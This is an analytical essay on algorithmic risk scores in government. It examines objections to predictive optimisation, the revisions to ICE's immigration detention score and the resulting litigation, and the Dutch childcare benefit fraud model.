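All seven objections apply when an authority uses a score to impose a burden such as detention. Wang and colleagues do not consider investigations separately, but several of their objections are weaker when the authority uses a score to investigate someone.

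| Objection | What engineers can do | If the score only selects people for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction does not identify the best action | Estimate the effect of each action | Weaker, because the next step is simply to check the facts |
| The recorded outcome is not the legal one | Find a better measure, if one exists | Still applies, but an investigator can look for the real offence or debt |
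| Training data come from other people or places | Retrain on local data | Still applies, though random checks can reveal it |
| Individual behaviour is hard to predict | Little | Much weaker, because the score only has to beat other ways of choosing |
| Errors fall unequally on groups | Shift errors between groups | Still applies, because one group may face more investigations |
| People cannot contest the score | Use simpler models and pay for appeals | Weaker if people can answer before they lose anything |
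| People change their behaviour | Use inputs that are hard to fake | Still applies, because fraudsters can learn to avoid selection |

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers must justify them before anyone uses them. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer. In the abstract of the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) drop that phrase and say instead that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms". They judge a system by whether it achieves the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its makers claim. An agency might meet that standard if it claimed only that its system finds more errors than random selection.

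They also say that technical fixes cannot remove the objections, yet they list some fixes among the alternatives because they think each moves a system away from their definition. Part of their disagreement with reformers is therefore about what to call an improved system. The rest is about how much an authority must prove. They demand the most proof when a public body imposes a serious burden on someone who cannot go elsewhere, as in pretrial detention.

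### Constitutional choices made by technicians

Yeung and Harkens ask who had the authority to make the choices built into a score. They divide the building of a scoring tool into four steps: choosing the data, training the model, testing it and designing the screen that officials see. Each step can settle a legal question, such as which considerations an official takes into account or whether she can give reasons. Testing only the tool's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it is lawful.

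Developers usually treat these matters as technical, so nobody reviews them as legal questions. The public knows how HART's designers weighed errors largely because a senior officer at Durham Constabulary wrote her master's thesis about the tool. Yeung and Harkens point out that the weighting did not suit the scheme. The rehabilitation programme excluded people with high or low scores, so scoring a high-risk person as low-risk did not change who could enter. Only errors that moved people into or out of the moderate band affected eligibility.

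The Gangs Matrix, a London police database that gave suspected gang members a "harm score", raised the same problem on a larger scale. People could be listed partly for sharing social media content that mentioned a gang. Some had no convictions, and police stopped and searched people on the list more often than the general population. The force did not publish the weights used in the score.

Authorities often defend a new tool by comparing it to an older one with the same purpose, and argue that existing legal powers cover both. Yeung and Harkens call this a fallacy, because a networked system can process data about far more people than an officer's notebook can, and is much harder to inspect. If a new tool is more dangerous than the old one, they want the legislature to authorise it expressly, after a public debate.

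Custody officers who work without software also strike a balance between detaining harmless people and releasing dangerous ones, but few write it down and nobody reviews it. HART's designers did write theirs down, which is why Yeung and Harkens could criticise it. Their argument is a reason to disclose such choices, but it is a reason to give up scoring only where no design can comply with the law. Pre-trial detention comes close to that case, because they think nobody can compile the record of offending that a lawful forecast would need. Scoring people for tax audits is easier to defend on this point, because a thorough audit can establish the legally relevant fact, which is how much tax the person owes.

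### Equal treatment under a punitive policy

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, based on a score that defendants could hardly challenge. O'Sullivan makes the same point about welfare, arguing that flagging poor families at equal rates across racial groups does not help if mass surveillance of the poor is itself wrong.

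Narayanan, a co-author of *Against Predictive Optimization*, thinks the focus on fairness has had practical drawbacks. Companies and governments have generally been willing to correct a biased algorithm when that was enough to fix the problem. They have been much harder to persuade to provide explanations and appeals, which require staff and money. He claims that a fairness audit does not address whether preventive detention is unjust, a question he does not claim to have settled.

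In a study he cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to answer this question quantitatively by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail very harmful, and the researchers concluded that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention.

In a hypothetical example, if people consider a month in jail half as bad as a serious assault, jailing someone for a month prevents more harm than it causes only if he would otherwise have more than a 50 per cent chance of committing such an assault in that time. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, cites ProPublica's finding that only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS rated as likely to commit violent crimes were later arrested for one. Survey answers about imaginary choices are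 an unreliable basis for an exact threshold, but the error would have to be very large to close the gap between the threshold and the forecast's accuracy. But the argument would fail if forecasts were much more accurate.

### Evidence about the person

A more fundamental objection applies even if the scores are accurate. Suppose a risk tool puts a defendant's risk at 40 per cent because 40 per cent of past defendants with the same features were rearrested. As Jorgensen explains, that figure describes how other people behaved, and better data would not change this.

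An American appeals court rejected similar reasoning in the case of Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. Prosecutors estimated the total amount using the average quantities seized from other smugglers at the same airport. The court sent the case back for resentencing because the figures concerned drug trafficking in general rather than Shonubi.

Ronald Dworkin argued that detaining someone on a statistical prediction is unjust, however accurate the prediction, because it denies that person equal respect as an individual. The legal philosopher Antony Duff holds that the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen finds much of this convincing but notes that if conviction ends the presumption, it gives no protection against the use of risk scores in sentencing.

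A difficulty for any strict version of this view is that all evidence relies on generalisation. A police officer who sees a man climb out of a window with a television draws on what such people are usually doing. The difference is that the man has done something himself, and could have avoided it. Jorgensen builds her own account around that point. She thinks the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law, and she would allow a factor in a prediction only under three conditions:

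- People can control it.
- The authority is open about using it, clearly enough for people to criticise the practice.
- Any unavoidable extra burden brings greater benefits to the same people who bear it.

These conditions exclude age, sex and race, which nobody chooses. They also exclude neighbourhood, income and previous contact with the police, which often reflect disadvantage. That would leave little for predicting street crime. Jorgensen is more hopeful about financial fraud and other white-collar crime, which she considers more predictable and which tends to have more victims per offence. Extra scrutiny is also usually only a nuisance to the well-resourced people who commit these crimes.

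Her argument therefore does not forbid every use of scores to choose whom to investigate. Whether a use is acceptable depends on how much the investigation burdens the person. Someone who receives a letter asking for documents can easily clear up a mistake, and the letter need not imply that she is dishonest. But when the IRS holds a low-income family's refund during an audit, the audit itself is a burden. By the same reasoning, a benefit-fraud score that relies on poverty or address looks more like a forecast of street crime than a search for corporate fraud.

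### What officials do without a score

Supporters of scoring reply that officials make predictions anyway. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which compared a machine-learning model with the decisions of judges in New York City, who set bail according to the risk that a defendant would miss court.

The comparison was difficult because, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, outcomes are known only for the defendants whom judges released. A judge might have jailed someone for a good reason missing from the data, such as behaviour in the courtroom. The researchers partly overcame this problem because cases were assigned to judges nearly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They could start with the people a lenient judge had released, use the model to select which of them to jail, and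 compare the results with those of a stricter judge.

In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. In the New York results, "crime" mainly means missing court. Racial disparities could fall at the same time. The researchers found similar results in national data and concluded that judges were treating irrelevant details as if they were informative. A later bail study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

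These studies are strong evidence that judges predict badly, but they don't show that prediction justifies detention. If Dworkin is right, a judge who jails someone on a hunch commits the same wrong as one who relies on a score, and the remedy is to detain fewer people. Narayanan adds that the bail study leaves open how much liberty society should give up for a given gain in safety.

Even so, the study poses a problem for anyone who would ban the score but keep preventive detention. In the simulation's best result, a court that jails 1,000 defendants would jail 419 fewer with no more missed appearances. That is an upper limit, and it assumes that judges would follow the model. In the Dane County trial, seeing an assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions. Jorgensen also warns against a likely use in which a high score is enough to justify detention but a judge may still detain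 people without one, which would add the score's errors to the judge's own.

### Other ways to choose

The best argument for using scores in investigations is that an agency with limited staff has to select cases somehow. Suppose it can check 1,000 of its 100,000 claims each year, and 10 per cent of claims contain an error. Random selection would find about 100 errors. A score that tripled the success rate would find 300, and 700 people with correct claims would face a check instead of 900.

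Random selection spreads the inconvenience more evenly. Each claimant could expect a check about once a century, whereas under scoring an honest claimant whose circumstances kept her score high might face one every year. Random checks would also give the agency reliable data on errors. Wang and colleagues suggest allocating scarce goods, such as university places, by partial lottery, which draws at random among people who meet a minimum standard. They doubt that lotteries suit bail. A court that drew lots would jail people for no reason, while a random check can be fair because it is reasonable to ask anyone to show that a claim is correct.

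Published rules are another option. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to broad groups, such as health workers and older people, instead of ranking individuals by predicted risk. Wang and colleagues think this worked well because people could understand the categories, argue about them and plan ahead. Rules are cruder than models, and organised groups can lobby for favourable treatment. An agency could still use statistics to help define its categories.

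Enforcement agencies often fear that publishing their criteria would help offenders escape. Jorgensen replies that publication does harm only if people can easily change what a criterion measures while continuing the offence. If a tax agency announces that it compares the wages an employer declares with payments from its bank account, an honest declaration may be the simplest way to avoid an audit. A rule based on claimants' addresses would be much easier to evade.

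An agency can combine rules with random selection. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims meet a published ground for suspicion, and staff can check 250. They could draw 200 at random from the 500, giving each a 40 per cent chance of being checked, and 50 from the other 9,500. The second draw would help show which errors the rule was missing. This method would probably find fewer errors than a good score, but a claimant could learn exactly why the agency had chosen her.

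Sometimes an authority can reduce the problem without choosing anyone to punish. Courts can send reminders, and a child-protection agency can give material help to a family whose main difficulty is poverty. Jorgensen would abolish cash bail as a general practice. She cites a typical bail amount of $10,000, while people held because they cannot pay have a median income of about $15,000 a year. Support will not stop someone who deliberately hides income or threatens a witness, but the authority can then act on evidence of what that person has done.

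## Do weights and rules stay tied to their legal purpose? The US immigration detention score

An agency can begin with a lawful target and sound rules, then change them once the system is in use. Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a score called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to help recommend whether to detain people while immigration courts decide whether to deport them. An ICE supervisor makes the final detention decision. ICE's parent body, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), revised the score's weights in 2014 and 2015, and in 2017 removed release as a possible recommendation.

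In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) published the RCA's scoring method for the first time. When they asked DHS in 2014 for records of how the RCA measured risk, it replied that it had none. They sued, and a settlement in January 2017 led to the release of more than 1,700 pages of rules, training guides and memos. Evans directs a law clinic for immigrants, and the article ends by calling for the abolition of immigration detention. Its legal conclusions therefore come from one side of a dispute, but it takes the points and thresholds from DHS's own documents.

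### What the score was supposed to measure

Immigration detention is a civil power, so the government may not use it as punishment. The Supreme Court has accepted it for two purposes: protecting the public from dangerous people and making sure people attend their immigration hearings. Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, write that DHS intended the RCA to curb detention by limiting it to people who posed one of these risks.

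Congress requires ICE to detain some people, including those with certain convictions. ICE has discretion over the rest, and its first decision often stands. Detainees must request a hearing to have an immigration judge review it, and judges have refused bond in about 54 per cent of such hearings since 2001. In a study of deportation cases from 2007 to 2012, only 14 per cent of detained people had a lawyer. From 2013, the RCA produced recommendations for 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

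### From a record to a recommendation

The RCA has four parts. An officer first looks for a "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy, serious illness or sole care of a child. The software then checks whether the law requires detention. After that it calculates a public safety score, mostly from criminal records, and a flight risk score, mostly from an interview. The main public safety points in the 2012 version were as follows.

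| Item in the record | Points |
|---|---|
| The charge or conviction that led to the encounter with ICE | 2 if low severity (traffic offences, drug possession), 4 if moderate (illegal entry, assault), 6 if high (robbery, arson), 7 if highest (murder, kidnapping) |
| A charge of domestic violence or driving under the influence (DUI) | 7, whatever its severity |
| The most serious other conviction | 0 to 7, usually fewer if it is old |
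| Remaining convictions | 1 to 4 |
| An open warrant for a violent crime | 5 |
| A suspected gang link | 7 |

The flight risk score added 5 points for a final deportation order with no appeal pending and 2 for having no stable address. It subtracted 2 points for having a spouse or child with US citizenship, and 1 each for living with close family, staying six months at one address or holding valid identification, so the total could be negative.

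The software converted each score into a level and looked up the combination in a table. For people whom the law did not require ICE to detain, and who had no special vulnerability, the 2012 table was:

| | Public safety 0 to 4 (low) | Public safety 5 to 11 (medium) | Public safety 12 or more (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight risk −5 or less (low) | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
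| Flight risk −4 to 1 (medium) | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| Flight risk 2 or more (high) | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

Bond is money a person pays to leave detention while their case continues. The RCA suggested $1,000 for each point in the sum of the two scores, so scores of 12 and −3 gave a bond of $9,000. "Supervisor to determine" meant the software made no recommendation.

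Even this first version seldom recommended release, because few people had enough family and community ties to reach −5. Defense One (2018) reported that the tool recommended release for about 1,500 people, or 0.6 per cent of cases, between July 2012 and December 2013, and that ICE officials often overrode those recommendations.

### The same man in 2013, 2014 and 2015

Suppose police stop a man for driving without a licence and ICE learns of him as a result. He has one other traffic conviction from the past five years. He has lived for years at the same address with his wife, a US citizen, and has valid identification.

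In 2013, the two traffic offences score 2 points each, giving him a public safety score of 4, the highest that counts as low. His wife, his shared home, his long stay there and his identification bring his flight risk to −5, which is also low. The RCA recommends release.

In January 2014, DHS lowered the top of the low public safety band from 4 to 3. The man's score is still 4, but that is now a medium risk, so the software no longer recommends release and leaves the decision to the supervisor. He loses the recommendation even though the same revision gave more weight to family ties and a settled address, which lowers his flight risk score from −5 to −10 and rates him as much less likely to abscond.

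In February 2015, DHS reduced most traffic offences to zero points. His public safety score drops to 0, his flight risk is still low, and the RCA recommends release again. Evans and Koulish consider this a genuine correction, since many states refuse driving licences to residents who cannot prove their immigration status. But for 13 months, the RCA had rated people with his record a medium risk to the public, although DHS had released no evidence that they had become more dangerous.

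### Agreement with supervisors becomes the target

The 2014 revision was a response to how supervisors had used the first version. By February 2013, they were overriding a quarter of its recommendations. Many of these overrides corrected a software mistake that recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast deportation procedure that requires detention. DHS fixed the mistake later that year.

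The next most common reason was local practice on DUI. Some field offices detained everyone with a DUI charge, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. In about 30 per cent of DUI cases, supervisors rejected the recommendation to offer bond and detained the person without bond. DHS officials planned to change the scoring of DUI cases to match current ICE policy, rather than tell the offices to follow the risk score.

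A memo accompanying the 2014 revision said the changes would align the RCA more closely with ICE's priorities and with the decisions users were already making, and predicted fewer overrides. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, citing a 2015 DHS review, reports that the override rate fell from nearly 22 per cent in the first year to 7.6 per cent after the changes.

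The override rate can fall without any change in who is detained. Suppose a field office arrests 100 people with the same record and family ties as the man in the example, and its supervisors detain 60 of them. In 2013, the supervisors would have to override the software 60 times and explain each decision in writing. In 2014, the same 60 detentions would involve no overrides or explanations, because the software makes no recommendation in these cases. The revision made agreement with existing practice the proxy objective, and an agency can improve on that measure without learning anything about who is dangerous or likely to flee.

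Agreement with experienced staff can be an acceptable target. The supervisors were right about expedited removal, and the 2014 revision moved some recommendations towards release. For example, it lowered the severity of petty larceny and illegal re-entry, and the software began to recommend release for people with a low public safety score and a medium flight risk. But supervisors as a group were stricter than the first version of the score. Soon after the national launch, the RCA recommended detention without bond for 47 per cent of people, and supervisors imposed it on 76 per cent. Supervisors also released 10 per cent, while the RCA recommended release for 0.8 per cent and left a fifth of cases to supervisors. *The Human Factor* (2019) studied officers' greater readiness to object in writing to low risk ratings than to high ones, and argues that policy preferences then entered the software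 as staff inserted, deleted and reweighted violations.

To tell whether the supervisors or the software had judged people better, DHS would have needed to know what happened to the people it released. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors, their weights and later changes to them, but received no documents showing where these had come from. According to a DHS guide, the method follows "current industry standard risk assessment techniques", but the released documents don't show that anyone checked the levels against missed hearings or new crimes. DHS may have checked them without releasing the results, but there is no published evidence for either the 2012 weights or their replacements.

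### Date of entry in place of flight risk

In 2014, the Obama administration announced new deportation priorities, which included people who had entered the country illegally since 1 January 2014. The February 2015 revision added these priorities to the flight risk score.

| Factor | 2012 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal entry after 1 January 2014 | not counted | not counted | 14 |
| Abuse of a visa or visa waiver | not counted | not counted | 7 |
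| Three or more voluntary returns or departures | 5 | 5 | not counted |
| Breach of an earlier bond | 1 | 2 | not counted |
| Spouse or child with US citizenship | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months or more at one address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Has a lawyer | −1 | −1 | not counted |

A score of 9 or more now counted as high. Someone who entered illegally in February 2014 and lived with a US citizen spouse in a settled home would get 14 points for the entry date and lose only 3 for the family and address, for a total of 11, a high flight risk. Someone with the same family and housing situation who entered in 2005 and had once broken the terms of a bond would score −3, a low risk. Community ties could subtract at most 6 points, so they could not bring a recent illegal entrant's score below 8, and only a score of 1 or less counted as low.

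The date of entry could help predict flight, since a recent arrival may well have fewer reasons to stay in one place, but the score already measured home and family directly. DHS had also stopped counting past absconding, which is more obviously connected to future absconding. Evans and Koulish also cite analyses of government data in which the vast majority of people in deportation cases attended their hearings. Their central objection is that only danger or risk of flight can legally justify detention before a case ends. The government may choose whom to deport first, but being a priority for deportation does not make someone likely to flee. A DHS guide to the 2015 revision listed the new priorities beside the recommendation each would typically produce.

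The same revision removed bond from the recommendations. The next table shows how many of the nine combinations of public safety and flight risk led to each result.

| Recommendation | 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Supervisor to determine | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Detain without bond | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Supervisors could still set a bond. If they accepted the recommendation instead, a person legally eligible for bond often had to wait weeks to ask a judge for one.

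The public safety score also gave weight to enforcement priorities. From 2015, a suspected gang link scored 9, enough for a high rating by itself. In a training example, officers were told to count a man as a gang member even though he had distanced himself from the gang since his teens. DUI and domestic violence had scored 7 from the start, the same as murder. When the software set a security level for people already in detention, it left out this extra weight and scored the offences by their ordinary severity. Evans and Koulish take this as proof that the designers knew the offences were overrated. This inference is weaker than their point about entry dates, because a drunk driver can be dangerous on the road but not in detention.

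### A legal rule coded wrongly

The RCA's check for mandatory detention is a hard constraint. If the charges in a deportation case are on a list, the software recommends detention without bond regardless of the person's scores, so the list has to match the statute.

Evans and Koulish found an apparent mistake in the software, which treated a conviction for violating a protection order, such as an order to stay away from a former partner, as a ground for mandatory detention. Congress made that conviction a ground for deportation but not for mandatory detention. People with this charge should have had their risk assessed and could have received a bond. Instead, ICE told them in its paperwork that they were not eligible for a judge's review, and they had to insist on one. Evans and Koulish think thousands of people may have received the wrong recommendation, but they have no count.

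The software's mistake about expedited removal favored the detainee, and it was discovered within months because supervisors kept overriding the software. The mistake about protection orders favored detention, and the people with the most reason to notice it could not see the rule. ICE does not give its summary of the assessment to the detainee, her lawyer or the immigration judge.

The check for special vulnerabilities was much less strict. DHS had told the United Nations refugee agency that ICE would not detain vulnerable people unless a statute required it. In the software, a vulnerability usually changed the recommendation from detention to "supervisor to determine", so the supervisor could still detain the person. In early 2013, ICE detained 63 per cent of the vulnerable people whom it had no legal duty to detain. The check may still have helped some people, since ICE released 27 per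 cent of those it identified as vulnerable, compared with 10 per cent of everyone it assessed. But vulnerable people may also have had less serious records.

### The end of the release recommendation

In 2017, DHS removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. According to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the department said it did so to match President Trump's executive order on border security. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing people while their cases continue.

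Accounts of the new version differ slightly. The New York Civil Liberties Union says in *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al* that the software now recommended detention for everyone. DHS's statement says only that it had removed "release", so some cases may still have gone to a supervisor without a recommendation. Under either account, someone who scored low on both scales could no longer be recommended for release.

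The union obtained ICE's data for the New York area through a freedom of information lawsuit. Between 2013 and June 2017, ICE released about 47 per cent of the people its own assessment rated low risk. From June 2017 to September 2019, it released 3 per cent. The software still estimated risk, but a low rating had almost no effect on whether ICE released someone.

The figures cannot separate the software's effect from the executive order's, because supervisors were responding to both. An instruction to detain everyone might have had the same result even if DHS had left the RCA alone. But the software change did remove one obstacle, since a supervisor who detained a low-risk person no longer had to reject a recommendation and write down why.

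ICE answered such criticism by saying that its staff still made the decisions. Above the Law's *ICE’s Bond Algorithm Has One Response* (2018) noted that staff could "theoretically override" a recommendation to detain. ICE later relied in court on its officers' discretion.

### Velesaca v. Decker

In February 2020, Jose Velesaca, whom ICE was holding without bond, brought a class action against the agency and its New York field office director, Thomas Decker. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, his lawyers, from the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, argued that the office had an unannounced policy of releasing nobody. They said this would breach the constitutional right to due process and immigration law, which entitles many people to an individual decision on release within 48 hours of arrest. The complaint cited the change to the RCA as part of the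 evidence.

The government mainly argued that no such policy existed, because officers exercised discretion in every case. It accepted that a no-release policy would conflict with the immigration statute and regulations, at least without formal rule-making first. The dispute was therefore mostly about facts, and the release figures became central to it.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (31 March 2020) barred the director from applying the policy and required the office to return to individual assessments of danger and flight risk. In his full opinion in May, he found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed, citing the rise in detention after 2017. He then ordered ICE to finish reconsidering the cases of current detainees by 5 June. The government appealed but withdrew the appeal in October,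 and by December the plaintiffs were asking the judge to enforce his order.

The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) announced in March 2022 that the case had led to a settlement, in which ICE agreed to make an individual decision about each person's custody. But the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) records a March 2025 news report that the practice had returned, with a detention rate of 99.8 per cent. Newsday reports that Hellerstein has since ruled that ICE was violating the settlement and ordered it to comply.

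The plaintiffs won without proving that any particular weight was wrong. They relied on a legal duty that a judge could state in a sentence and on figures showing that ICE was not fulfilling it. The injunction covered only the New York field office, although DHS had changed the software nationwide.

### The Hurricane Score and ELITE

ICE has since added other tools. DHS's *Hurricane Score*, an entry in the department's 2025 inventory of AI systems, describes a score from 1 to 5 for people whom ICE supervises in the community instead of detaining. Higher scores mean a higher estimated risk of absconding. DHS built the model itself, trained it on closed cases from the supervision programme and began using it in February 2019. In a 2024 letter described by Fortune (2024), DHS's chief AI officer said its inputs include the number of violations, time spent in the programme and whether the person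 has a travel document.

According to the inventory, officers consider the score alongside other information when they review how closely to supervise someone, including what monitoring technology to use. DHS says it tested the model before use and that its own chief AI officer reviewed it, but the entry gives no accuracy figures. DHS also says that law, operational limits or government guidance rule out an individual appeal, although it admits that a false score could lead to stricter requirements.

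The inventory mentions only supervision, but Mijente's *Automating Deportation* (2024), a campaign report, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis* allege that the Hurricane Score is also linked to the RCA and to decisions about detention. Using the score for detention would raise concerns about accuracy as well as liberty, because all of the training cases come from people whom ICE had chosen to supervise, and the model could be badly wrong about people ICE has just arrested. For its stated use, the score has a better target than the 2015 version of the RCA, because it is at least trained on records of absconding.

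ELITE, which ICE began using in June 2025, helps officers find people. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, another inventory entry, says the system uses large language models to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. Officers review the resulting leads and decide which to act on. Palantir, a data analytics company, supplies the system and had not appeared in the department's AI inventory before, according to FedScoop.

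Federal guidance quoted in Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) defines an AI system as "high impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. DHS puts the Hurricane Score in this category but excludes ELITE, saying that ELITE's AI only produces addresses, which officers check.

Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* describes a more powerful system than the inventory entry does. It reports that ICE uses ELITE to identify targets and direct operations using "confidence scores", and that the tool favours sending officers to whole neighbourhoods over certainty about a single address. The inventory entry does not mention confidence scores. If the report is right, DHS's reasoning covers the step that reads the documents but not the step that decides where officers go. Even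 an accurate address shows only where a person may be found, and officers would still need separate legal grounds to arrest anyone there.

### What would have kept the RCA tied to its purpose?

Those who would correct the target can argue that flight risk is one of the easier legal purposes to measure. Immigration courts know who fails to appear, so DHS could have published the share of released people at each flight risk level who missed a hearing. A score dominated by entry dates might have failed that test. The change to traffic offences also shows how quickly designers can fix a bad weight. But DHS controlled every revision of a score meant to restrain its own detention decisions, so a better target in 2012 would not have stopped it from choosing a worse one in 2015.

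The RCA strengthens the case for hard constraints, with a reservation about who writes them. Its strictest rule required a recommendation to detain, and no equally strict rule protected people with low scores. If the software had required officers to enter specific evidence of danger or flight risk before recording a detention, DHS could still have removed that requirement, but a court would have understood the change at once. The 14 points for recent entry, by contrast, stayed out of public view for five years. The mistake about protection orders shows that detainees' lawyers need to see the coded rules too.

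Relying on the deciding official works worst. Supervisors often overrode the software in its first year, but many of their overrides replaced bond with detention, and DHS then adjusted the software to match them. After 2017, supervisors could still release people, but in New York they almost never did so for those rated low risk. Experiments on overrides usually test how individuals respond to a recommendation, while at ICE the same leadership directed both the software and the staff.

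Evans and Koulish would abolish immigration detention. Abolishing only the score would have achieved much less, because field offices were already detaining everyone with a DUI charge before the RCA was changed to match, and an office can refuse all releases without software. The RCA also kept rating people's risk, and without that record the NYCLU could not have shown that ICE was detaining people it considered low risk.

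## Does a fairness correction hold in use? Benefit-fraud scores in the Netherlands

DHS changed its detention score for years without publishing any test of whether it predicted danger or flight. Dutch authorities have disclosed much more about three discontinued scores they used to find errors and fraud in benefit claims, including what happened when they tried to make the scores fairer. The national tax authority removed nationality from its childcare benefit model in 2018. Rotterdam changed the inputs to its welfare model four times. Amsterdam tested its model for bias, corrected the model and then tried it on new applications.

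### The childcare benefit model

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and often checks claims later, so a parent who fails the check must repay money. Enforcement became stricter after 2013, when journalists revealed that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits and then leave. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud at nearly 35,000 over six years. Another estimate is about 26,000 between 2005 and 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

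From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority used a model to choose which claims to check by hand. The junior finance minister described the model in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every new or changed claim a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked the highest-scoring claims, and the number checked depended on how many staff were available.

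The developers trained the model on claims that staff had found to be correct or incorrect. Its proxy objective was therefore to predict whether a claim was incorrect, regardless of the amount or whether the parent had lied or misread the form. O'Sullivan describes a model directed to maximise recovery, but that description fits the tax authority's incentives better than the model. In *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), Amnesty International argues that officials had a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible to prove that the system was efficient. It also says the model reinforced an existing institutional bias linking ethnicity with crime.

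The staff who checked a claim knew neither its score nor why the model had selected it. Hiding the score could have stopped them from deferring to it. But without knowing the reason for the selection, they could not tell a parent why they were checking her claim, or notice that the model had selected it for a bad reason.

### Removing nationality

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with two nationalities counted as Dutch if either was Dutch. The tax authority included this input partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because its staff had found more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch nationality.

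The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the practice in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). Under Dutch law, a foreign parent must be lawfully resident to have a right to the benefit, but the model had no input for residence status. The authority concluded that using nationality was unlawful, because a less intrusive method was available, and discriminatory, because the unequal treatment was disproportionate to its aim. In 2021 it fined the finance minister.

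The tax authority had already removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018, because nationality no longer improved the predictions. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the model had by then received more examples of correct claims from people without Dutch nationality. This complicates Amnesty International's account, in which a self-learning model created a discriminatory loop. Retraining the model on its own selections could have produced such a loop, but for nationality it had the opposite effect. The developers had also added some randomly selected claims to the training data, which tends to weaken a loop.

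Removing nationality left a related input in the model, the age of a person's citizen service number. The ministry disclosed this in a second letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). According to the model's documentation, the input was meant to show how long someone had been in the country.

The ministry also analysed about 79,000 people whose claims for childcare or rent benefit were checked by staff between 2014 and 2019 because the model had selected them. Single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The ministry found that someone who had scored differently on one characteristic would probably still have been in the highest-risk group, because other characteristics also raised the score. So nationality alone did not cause anyone's selection, and removing it from the model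 would have spared few people a check.

Some of the over-representation may not be due to bias, since people with low incomes receive the largest benefits. The ministry accepted this only as a partial explanation and said it could not rule out bias.

### From a flag to a demand for everything

When the model selected a new claim, the parent could wait several months for the first payment. If she was already receiving the benefit, she kept getting the old amount, but any increase was delayed. Staff who found something wrong asked her for documents. If she did not send them, or if the tax authority failed to file them properly, the authority could wrongly reduce her benefit.

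The financial damage came mainly from the next step, when staff could stop the benefit and reclaim it if information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of her share of the childcare bill. For example, if a year of care cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €11,000, the parent owed €1,000. If she paid only €900, staff could demand the whole €11,000 back.

The 2005 benefits statute had no hardship clause. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, accepted demands for full repayment. It then ruled that the tax authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate. The statute had therefore allowed a less harsh reading before then.

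Officials also went further than the statute. A special fraud team investigated childcare agencies and treated their clients as suspects. In April 2014 it classified 317 clients of an agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, although visits to the agency's childminders had produced no evidence of fraud. In many such cases, officials assumed without supporting figures that 80 per cent of the parents were guilty. Parents they marked as having acted with intent or gross negligence lost access to the standard repayment plan.

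| What happened to parents | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Staff checked some groups more often | The model, and fraud investigations that used nationality directly |
| Payments waited until staff had finished a check | Official practice built around the model |
| Lost documents counted against the parent | Official practice |
| A small mistake led to a demand for the whole benefit | The statute, as officials and courts read it until 2019 |
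| Parents could not find out what they had done wrong | Official practice, made worse because staff did not know why the model had selected a claim |

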